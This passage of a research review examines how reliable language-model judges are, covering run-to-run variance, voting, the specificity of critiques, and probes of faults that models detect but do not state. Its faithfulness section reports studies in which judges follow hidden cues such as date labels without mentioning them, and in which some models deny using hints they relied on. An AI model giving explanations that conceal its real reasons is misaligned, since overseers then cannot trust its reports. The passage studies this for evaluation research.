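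Even so, a small change can alter the ranking when models have similar scores. Three runs of Yorke's standard judge ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same top three models in all ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini judged the models ten times. The uncertainties were small compared with the full range of model scores but similar to the gaps between neighboring models.

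Running the judge again does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of prompts. Ayyagari separated this uncertainty from the judge's randomness by simulating new samples of prompts. With one Gemini 2.5 Pro verdict per prompt, the order of six of the nine neighboring pairs of models on Arena-Hard was uncertain. The number was still six after averaging ten verdicts per prompt, which removes most of the judge's randomness. For ranking these models, more prompts would help more than more rationales. Someone who uses each verdict separately, for example to label training data or to decide whether one answer is safe, does not benefit from random errors canceling out in an average.

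### What averaging and voting recover

Averaging makes individual scores more repeatable, at a rate that is easy to predict. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spacecraft planning problem five times each. The reliability of one score, meaning the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between solutions, was 0.748. Averaging five scores divides the remaining 0.252 by five, so the reliability should rise to

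0.748 / (0.748 + 0.252 / 5) = 0.937,

which is also the figure the paper reports. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. In the earlier example, getting from 0.62 to 0.31 would take 40 rationales.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether repetition also improves accuracy by comparing human labels with the judge's verdicts on whether summaries were consistent. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of consistent and inconsistent summaries that the judge identifies correctly.

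| Judge | One sampled run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority verdict of three runs scored between 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points higher than a single run. Turning sampling off made each judge repeatable but slightly less accurate, although the losses were small enough to be due to chance. Without sampling, a judge repeats its verdict because it always produces the same rationale, and there is no particular reason to expect that rationale to be the best one.

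A model judge needs many more votes to give a stable verdict on close comparisons than on clear ones. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers, so this figure includes any effect of order. A single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of about three votes raised this to 90%, and taking the majority of eleven raised it to 95%. On the 15 less stable questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%. When the judges scored answers individually, 44.7% of the variance was noise between runs on the same question. With only 29 questions and deliberately similar answers, the exact numbers may not carry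 over to other uses. But they show why a fixed number of votes wastes effort on easy questions and is too small for hard ones.

More votes don't always make the majority more accurate. Dadkhahi and colleagues drew four or twelve verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, half in each order, and allowed ties. They compared a plain majority vote with a method that also uses the margin of victory and the number of ties. If c₊ and c₋ are the votes for the two answers, the margin is

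½ log((c₊ + 1) / (c₋ + 1)).

The margin is 1.15 for a vote of nine to nothing and 0.09 for five to four, though both count as the same result under a plain majority vote. The method uses a small set of labeled examples to determine how the margin and the share of ties translate into probabilities. It then picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, which means naming a winner only if its probability is above one half and calling a tie otherwise.

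The table gives the average error, counting 1 for confusing a tie with a win and 2 for choosing the wrong winner. The first two rows are translations, and the rest are categories of RewardBench 2.

| Task | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.588 |
| Chinese to English | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
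| Factuality | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| Focus | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.332 | 0.287 |
| Mathematics | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.306 | 0.285 |
| Precise instructions | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.414 |
| Safety | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.285 |
| Ties | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.094 | 0.081 |

With twelve votes instead of four, the plain majority improved on both translation tasks but got worse on all six categories of RewardBench 2. The calibrated method improved on every task, and with only four votes it already beat the plain majority with twelve. It had the advantage of labeled examples, from which it could learn how readily this judge calls a tie. That matters because small changes in the prompt moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of ties from 12.4% to 37.6% on a set of translations that people had rated equal.

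One possible reason for the majority's losses is that the most common verdict on some questions is wrong, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes this effect for answers rather than verdicts, in small models working on hard science questions. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which questions voting would help with there. This is a problem for Yagubyan's proposal to start with five to ten votes and add more on close questions, since a judge can also give the same wrong verdict repeatedly.

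Each extra vote takes more computation, because the judge has to write a new rationale. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), another experiment on answers, voting over three samples took roughly three times as much computation and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. Reading the mean score from the token probabilities takes only one run, but if the judge writes a rationale first, the mean doesn't capture the variation between rationales. Some developers instead train verifiers to write many critiques and vote over them, as a later section describes.

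## Are the explanations specific, and do they give the reasons for the verdict?

Explanations have uses beyond their effect on the verdict. A person may use the reasons to check the verdict, and a model revising an answer needs a description of what to fix. An explanation is too vague for either use if it would fit many different answers and does not let a reader locate the fault.

Suppose someone asks a model when a train arrives if it leaves at 2:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. The model answers, "95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes, so it arrives at 4:05." The right time is 4:15. A generic critique would be, "The approach is reasonable, but there is a calculation error, and the steps could be clearer." This is true, but it also fits many other wrong answers. A specific critique would be, "The conversion is right, but adding 1 hour and 35 minutes to 2:40 gives 4:15." This fits few other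 answers, and a reader can check it in seconds. A specific critique can also be wrong, but its mistake is easy to see, for example if it gives 95 minutes as 1 hour and 45 minutes.

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) uses a five-point scale to rate how specific feedback on Estonian essays is. The lowest level is for feedback that "could fit almost any essay", and the highest is for feedback that would need major changes to fit another one. Raters must ignore whether the feedback is correct and must not score by length alone. By this standard, the evaluation steps that only paraphrase the criteria are completely generic, since they would fit any text.

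Another way to test whether feedback is specific is to pair it with the wrong text and see whether it fits any worse. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) did this with reviews of scientific papers and concluded that models can write feedback that isn't generic. But *GoodPoint* (2026) describes the paper reviews of untrained models as bland and general, especially those of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Longer reviews weren't necessarily more specific. Qwen3-8B made an average of 20.9 points per paper, while human reviewers made 5.7.

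### What specific feedback adds to a revision

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of specific and generic feedback. Each of two versions of GPT-3.5 wrote an answer, wrote feedback on it and revised it, for up to four rounds. In the first setup, the prompt's examples showed feedback that named the phrases to change and proposed a concrete improvement, such as "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop". In the second, the feedback was generic, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and in the third, the model revised without feedback. The code score is the percentage of programs that the model made faster, and the other two scores measure how often raters preferred the result.

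| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing an acronym | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on all three tasks, but generic feedback gave most of the improvement on two of them. For acronyms, generic feedback accounted for 6.0 of the 8.4 points gained over revising without feedback. The experiment also can't separate the effect of finding a fault from the effect of supplying the remedy. In one of Madaan and colleagues' examples, the feedback on a slow loop includes the formula that should replace it, so the model only has to copy the formula.

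### Do judges find the same faults as people?

A judge can pick the better answer and still give poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaJudge, a method for detecting this by comparing a judge's reasons with those of human experts. The experts' reasons come from HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs in which experts chose the better response and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped generic remarks, and the researchers kept the pairs with three to seven points.

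The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and then gives its verdict. Another model matches the judge's list with the human one and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that mentions a problem only in general terms, without locating it, scores 0. Each reason can match only one human point, so a single broad statement can't earn credit for several. The result is called rationale consistency:

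rationale consistency = average over pairs of (total score of the best matching) / (number of human points).

In one example, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the idea of playing a game in advance. The expert preferred response B and made four points: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, while response B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3-mini and the larger o3 also preferred B, so accuracy alone would rate them as equal. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B included a statement that its ads were under 100 characters, used emoji and labeled its options. It had not checked the length of either response, and it scored 0 out of 4. The explanation from o3 mentioned the length, the missing name and the missing idea, and scored 3 out of 4.

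The same gap appeared across the benchmark of 19 models. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but also had much lower rationale consistency. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure.

That figure measures how many of the human points a judge found. A sound reason that the expert left out doesn't count, so the figure doesn't mean that 60% of the judges' reasons were bad. A judge limited to five reasons also can't score above 5/7 on a pair with seven human points. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute level, and it seems reliable. Two different matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on a set of creative writing that other people had annotated (rank correlation 0.85).

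*R-Align* (2026) reduces the cost of human explanations by replacing most of them with reference rationales written by Gemini 3 Pro. In two of its three datasets, Gemini receives the correct verdict before writing its reasons, so the reference may be a justification made up to fit that verdict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that training a judge only on its verdicts makes its reasons worse. The judge gets the same reward whether it checks the evidence or guesses from appearances, so it has no incentive to check. After such training, rationale consistency dropped from 0.251 to 0.211, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge also more often named a type of fault without saying where it was, as in "the code has a logical error".

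When the reward required both a correct verdict and matching reasons, rationale consistency rose to 0.372 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also became more accurate. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, the collection of difficult response pairs, compared with 70.0% after training on verdicts alone. Much of this gain may come from human explanations containing more information than a single preferred answer. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

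### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested the verdicts and rationales of twelve judges. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator compared the two responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed. The annotator also wrote two or three sentences to justify each of the five decisions, under guidelines that ruled out vague rationales.

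The judges had the same decisions to make, either on all five criteria at once or on one at a time. They did each version twice, once giving only a verdict and once writing a rationale of one or two sentences first. People called 94.6% of the pairs a tie on safety, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have high accuracy on that criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore mainly report macro-F1, the average of a judge's separate scores for "A", "B" and "tie". Each score falls when the judge misses that verdict or gives it wrongly.

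Rationales raised the average macro-F1 from 38.3 to 39.6 when the judges decided on all criteria at once, but lowered it from 38.1 to 36.6 when they decided on one at a time. The gain came largely from three small judges that often failed to give a readable verdict. When asked for rationales, Qwen2.5-7B gave a readable verdict 90% of the time instead of 73%, and Phi-4-mini 78% instead of 63%, though Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 75%. The three gained 7.0 points of macro-F1 on average, while six of the other nine judges got worse. Llama-3.1-70B gave fewer readable verdicts with rationales, dropping from 98% to 84%.

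Seven judges gave readable verdicts at least 90% of the time in every condition. On average, rationales made no difference to these judges' performance when they assessed all criteria together, but lowered it by 2.0 points when they assessed one at a time. Across all twelve judges, rationales lowered one-at-a-time performance most on truthfulness, by 4.6 points. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning helps little with factual knowledge.

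Mikhailov and colleagues studied the rationales with a small model trained to decide whether one text supports another. For each rationale, the model picked the statement that the rationale supported most: that A is better, that B is better or that they are equally good. The table shows how often this choice matched the judge's own verdict and how often it matched the human one. Coverage is how strongly the judge's rationale supports the sentences in the human rationale. The three rationale columns leave out Yoruba, where the method was unreliable.

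| Judge | Macro-F1 without rationales | Rationale supports judge's verdict (%) | Rationale supports human verdict (%) | Coverage of human reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 86.9 | 58.3 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 77.9 | 54.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.5 | 73.0 | 52.4 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.2 | 75.7 | 54.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.3 | 70.9 | 55.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.6 | 76.2 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
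| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.7 | 73.7 | 46.9 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.6 | 70.8 | 50.5 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.8 | 75.8 | 52.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 | 64.3 | 44.7 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 | 60.1 | 42.3 | 25.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 63.4 | 45.8 | 29.9 |

Every judge's rationales supported its own verdict far more often than the human verdict. GPT-4o mini agreed with people much less than GPT-5 did, but its rationales fit its verdicts almost as well as GPT-5's did.

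People then checked 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. They saw only the rationale, without the instruction or the responses, and had to say which response it favored. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. When the verdict was right, they inferred it from 85% of the rationales. So readers can't use a rationale's coherence to judge whether the verdict is right.

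On the same sample, the automatic measure recovered the judge's verdict from 79% of the rationales for correct verdicts and 70% of those for wrong ones. The human readers found no such difference, so the gap may not be a useful warning that a verdict is wrong. The measure agreed with the readers on only 72% of the rationales, ranging from 54% for Qwen3-32B to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may therefore lead the table partly because its rationales are easier for the small model to read.

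Measures of coherence also can't detect vagueness. "Response B is more accurate" is consistent with a verdict for B but gives the reader almost no information. *PRIMEAPE* also measures support, or whether the human rationale backs up the judge's sentences. This probably favors vague judges, since a specific human reason usually implies a general one. Coverage works in the opposite direction and should penalize vagueness. Consistent with this, when judges took one criterion at a time, their rationales were twice as long, support fell from 22.5% to 12.7% and coverage rose slightly, from 29.4% to 31.1%. However, Mikhailov and colleagues did not check either measure against human ratings.

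"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work another person reviewed. In one example, the instruction concerned a survey tool's unique selling points. The annotator preferred response A, finding it richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B, saying that A presented general benefits of online software as unique to the product. Gemini's reason is more specific and may well be right. Disagreements about truthfulness are better evidence of error than disagreements about overall quality.

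### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Even a specific and correct rationale may leave out what decided the verdict. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) traces the evidence for this in modern language models to Turpin and colleagues' 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor in its explanation, the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. They found that such cues could systematically influence models without ever appearing in their explanations. Later experiments found the same in reasoning models, some of which denied having seen a hint they had used.

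*The Silent Judge* (2025) applied this idea to judges by labeling one response as new, from 2025, and the other as old, from 1950, and then swapping the labels. The texts stayed the same, so any consistent change in the verdict had to come from the labels. The judges, especially GPT-4o, favored whichever response was labeled as new. They also preferred responses labeled as human-written to those labeled as model-written. Their rationales did not mention the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also describe judges whose verdicts follow such cues while their rationales give other reasons.

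Cue tests work only when the cue changes the model's answer. A model that ignores the cue, such as a professor's opinion, passes whether or not its explanations are accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests no longer suit frontier models. It reports that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the cues reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

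Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. It has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer to it and the second case. It predicts the first model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
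4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the gain is 0.0955 / 0.275 = 0.35. Dividing by the largest possible increase accounts for the fact that a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve.

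Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about health, business and ethics, averaging the results of five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains ranging from 11% for the smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Explanations from very small models helped least, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. For example, the gain was 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. More reasoning made little difference. For the Qwen3 models, the short explanation written for the user helped the predictors more than the chain of thought, which was more than five times as long.

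These results are more favorable than the early ones. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but this had no relation to how well the explanations helped them predict the model's behavior.

Any sensible account of the first answer might help the predictor, so a positive gain doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making, but about nine tenths of the gain remained when another family's model wrote the explanation.

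Some of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes in the model's answer that don't occur. Without an explanation, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which the model gave the same answer. With one, this fell to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest predictors, which made this error less often, gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

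Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation never mentioned gender.

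Explanations improved predictions least in ethics, with an average gain of 6% on ethical dilemmas compared with 43% on diabetes diagnosis. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse than giving no explanation. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%.

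The questions in these experiments were yes-or-no decisions about short profiles, where it is easy to find a similar profile that differs in one or two details. There is no obvious similar case when a judge compares two essays, and Mayne and colleagues have not extended the measure to free text. Most of the direct evidence on whether judges' explanations are faithful therefore still comes from cue tests, which can reveal a hidden reason only if the researchers planted it.

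## Do models detect faults that they do not put into words?

A critique can miss a fault even when the same model's score indicates that something is wrong. For example, a model might give a summary a 90% chance of being flawed but criticize only a comma. Anyone relying on the critique would miss the real problem. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure how much critiques leave out in this way by comparing how well the same models write answers, recognize bad ones and say what is wrong with them.

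### One model for every task

Their main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries, and the researchers then collected human examples of five related tasks:

- saying whether an answer has a flaw
- writing a critique that names a flaw
- saying whether a critique is valid and helpful
- revising an answer with the help of a critique
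- revising an answer without one

They trained five models of differing ability, each to imitate the contractors on all of these tasks. If a single model can recognize a mistake in one task, it should in principle be able to use that knowledge in the others. If separate models had answered and critiqued, a missed flaw could simply mean that the critic was the weaker model.

The critiques helped people find flaws. Contractors who saw eight critiques from the best model found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for contractors working alone. Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so other contractors wrote misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The contractors who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of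 those written without, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though, and the summaries were fairly easy for people to check. A later section covers newer tests of whether critiques help people.

Larger models also wrote better critiques of their own work, although their work was harder to fault. Contractors found no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. When a summary had a flaw, larger models were more likely to write a helpful critique. Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than people's.

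Small models didn't improve their summaries by revising them, with or without a critique, while large models improved them both ways. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. With eight critiques, this method did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which takes a similar amount of computation. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work better than either. The results were noisy, but they give no sign that critiques are the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

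### Measuring the gap between detecting and critiquing

To compare the three abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues used each of them to choose between two answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. For generation (G), the researchers take one of them at random.
3. For discrimination (D), they read the probability the model gives to each answer having a flaw, and keep the answer with the lower one.
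4. For critiquing (C), the model has to write a critique of each answer. A person checks whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious critique.
5. They then compare the quality of the answers that each method kept.

When a model chooses between two answers to the same question, it can't score well just by recognizing which questions are hard. If the answer it keeps is compared with one of the two picked at random, a perfect selector scores 75%. Half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time the selector's better answer wins.

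If D does better than C, the model can tell which answer is worse but can't explain why well enough for a person to make the same choice. The researchers tested this on summaries and on tasks where a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What a valid critique must name | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing an aspect of a text | A real flaw, in a person's judgment | D |
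| 3-SAT: making every clause of a logical formula true | A clause that is still false | D |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | C |
| RACE: answering several questions about a text | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | C |

An appendix also lists alphabetizing words among the tasks on which C did better. D and C both beat G, except where the models couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, D's lead over C stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. On most of the other tasks, D may have weakened relative to C as models grew, but on RACE it strengthened.

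These comparisons are somewhat unfair to both sides. C gets help from a check, and D doesn't. Suppose one of two sums is right and the other is wrong. The model must name a wrong digit in each, and the check always rejects its critique of the right sum. If the model names a wrong digit correctly in half of the wrong sums, the check identifies the right sum in half of the pairs. C picks at random in the rest, so it chooses the right sum 75% of the time. The model could achieve this without any idea which sum was wrong. Saunders and colleagues suspect that D would win on these tasks if the model had to assess its own critiques, but they didn't test this.

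One study asked a model to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. In one version, the model wrote several critiques of each summary and rated how helpful they were, and the highest rating was used as the sign of a flaw. Writing more critiques made this method more accurate, but never as accurate as having the model score directly whether a summary was flawed, possibly because a helpful critique can still be about something trivial.

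D may also have an unfair advantage because a model can judge summaries by cues that aren't faults. For instance, it might mark down a summary because it recognizes the style of a contractor whose work was often criticized, and it would then have no fault to report. The training data were also uneven, with about 31,000 examples of judging summaries but only about 15,000 of critiquing them. Because the models learned by imitation, they were also unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. Different training or prompting might have led them to put more faults into words.

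The 3-SAT result is harder to dismiss, because a list of true and false values has no writing style and D outperformed C even though the check helped C. D may have done better because a score can combine weak evidence from many clauses, while a critique has to pick one. With a sum, a critique has only six or seven digits to choose from, so a guess is more likely to be right.

### Reading correctness from activations

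Since 2022, most research on this question has looked in a model's activations for information that its output doesn't state. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, from the activations alone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether probes could predict the correctness of the intermediate answers that reasoning models often reach before the final one. They split the chains of thought of six open models where words such as "wait" marked a new attempt, and had another model label each intermediate answer as right or wrong. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations at the end of each attempt. On new questions from the same dataset, the probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model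 on competition mathematics. Their expected calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

The models seemed to make little use of this information. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough, they cut token use by up to 24% without losing accuracy. The models had often kept reasoning after reaching an answer that the probe could classify as correct.

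However, probes trained on one kind of problem didn't always work on another. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.82 on similar problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. The probes could also be partly measuring how hard a question is. Zhang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so a probe that recognized easy questions would do fairly well without detecting any errors. The best-of-two method avoids this problem because it compares two answers to the same question.

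In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of this knowledge isn't hidden. They asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a small change made the other half invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time, but a probe told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

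The token probabilities explain most of the difference. The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this margin gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe. Counting only a large enough margin as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

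| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of probe | Accuracy with a new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

In the two larger models, the probe added only about 0.01 to the AUROC. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no".

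Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how people normally use them. For these conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better. For the 4B model, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 under the strict standard of correctness, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models' mistakes were often visible in the text as fragments or unfinished conclusions. A probe that predicts correctness therefore doesn't prove that a model has detected an error it didn't put into words, unless researchers rule out such visible signs.

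This fits the 2022 results, in which D also came from token probabilities rather than written verdicts. Someone who can read those probabilities can recover a lot that the model doesn't write. But a more accurate yes-or-no verdict still doesn't show where the fault is, and none of these probes tested whether the model could name it.

### Noticing errors without mentioning them

Researchers can plant an error in a model's reasoning to test how the model handles a mistake whose location they know. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models and let the models continue. In one example, the chain of thought carried the mistake through to a result of $20, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18, without ever mentioning the discrepancy.

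On grade-school problems, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct final answer after a wrong chain of thought in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the chain of thought in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error in the chain of thought (42.7%) than only in the final answer (20.1%).

The models may simply have solved the problem again while writing the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question from the model in one test and made its answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. The models still made silent corrections in both. These results make it less likely that the models solved the problem again but don't rule it out, because a chain of thought may repeat all the numbers needed to do so.

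Models silently corrected their own errors much less often than planted ones. Without planted mistakes, a wrong chain of thought led to a right answer on at most 1.9% of questions. That figure is low partly because few chains were wrong. Among the wrong chains, between 0% and 11% ended in a right answer, depending on the model and dataset. A likely reason for the difference is that planted mistakes appear in problems the model could usually solve, while its own tend to appear where it lacks the ability to do better. High detection rates for planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how many of its own errors a model notices.

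Phan and colleagues also tested whether they could make the models more critical. They averaged the activations during silent corrections, subtracted the average for ordinary correct answers, and added the difference to the models' activations as they worked. On a benchmark of worked solutions to mathematics problems, this raised the share of errors the models found by about 5 percentage points, while subtracting the difference made them find fewer. When Qwen3-4B had to recover from planted errors, adding the difference raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

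So the activations affect whether a model reports an error. But part of the gain may come from models reporting errors more often in general, since Qwen3-4B also rejected more correct solutions. The gains were small on ordinary problems. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 94.3% to 95.0% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one type of number puzzle. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, could stop the model from verifying its answers.

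A model that detects an error may still fail to act on it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced an earlier step in arithmetic problems with a wrong result and had small Qwen and Llama models continue from there. Probes detected the wrong step with an AUROC above 0.98, and above 0.91 for types of error they had not seen in training. Yet the four models tested without long reasoning never expressed doubt in 258 runs each. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only very high or very low values, and error rates were similar for both.

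The probes couldn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong because of the planted error, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The models' general uncertainty about the next token was also a poor sign of the planted error, unlike the token probabilities in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Villuri and colleagues asked directly whether a conclusion was right, while Goel and colleagues mostly waited for the models to volunteer a doubt and never asked them to look for a mistake in the earlier steps. The models didn't mention the error, but Goel and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out that they could have.

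In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors by having Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then asking it directly to judge its answers. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the line break after each answer, before the model had read the request to check it. On the wrong answers, the probe's AUROC for predicting whether the model would accept or reject them was 0.89, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence.

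The probe predicted the model's verdict, not the truth, and it could separate the errors the model would catch from the ones it would miss. This doesn't show that the model had noticed the errors it accepted. A second result is better evidence of information that the model did not put into words. When the model replaced a wrong answer, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance. The activations therefore contained a little information about which errors the model could fix.

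### Can models report their internal states?

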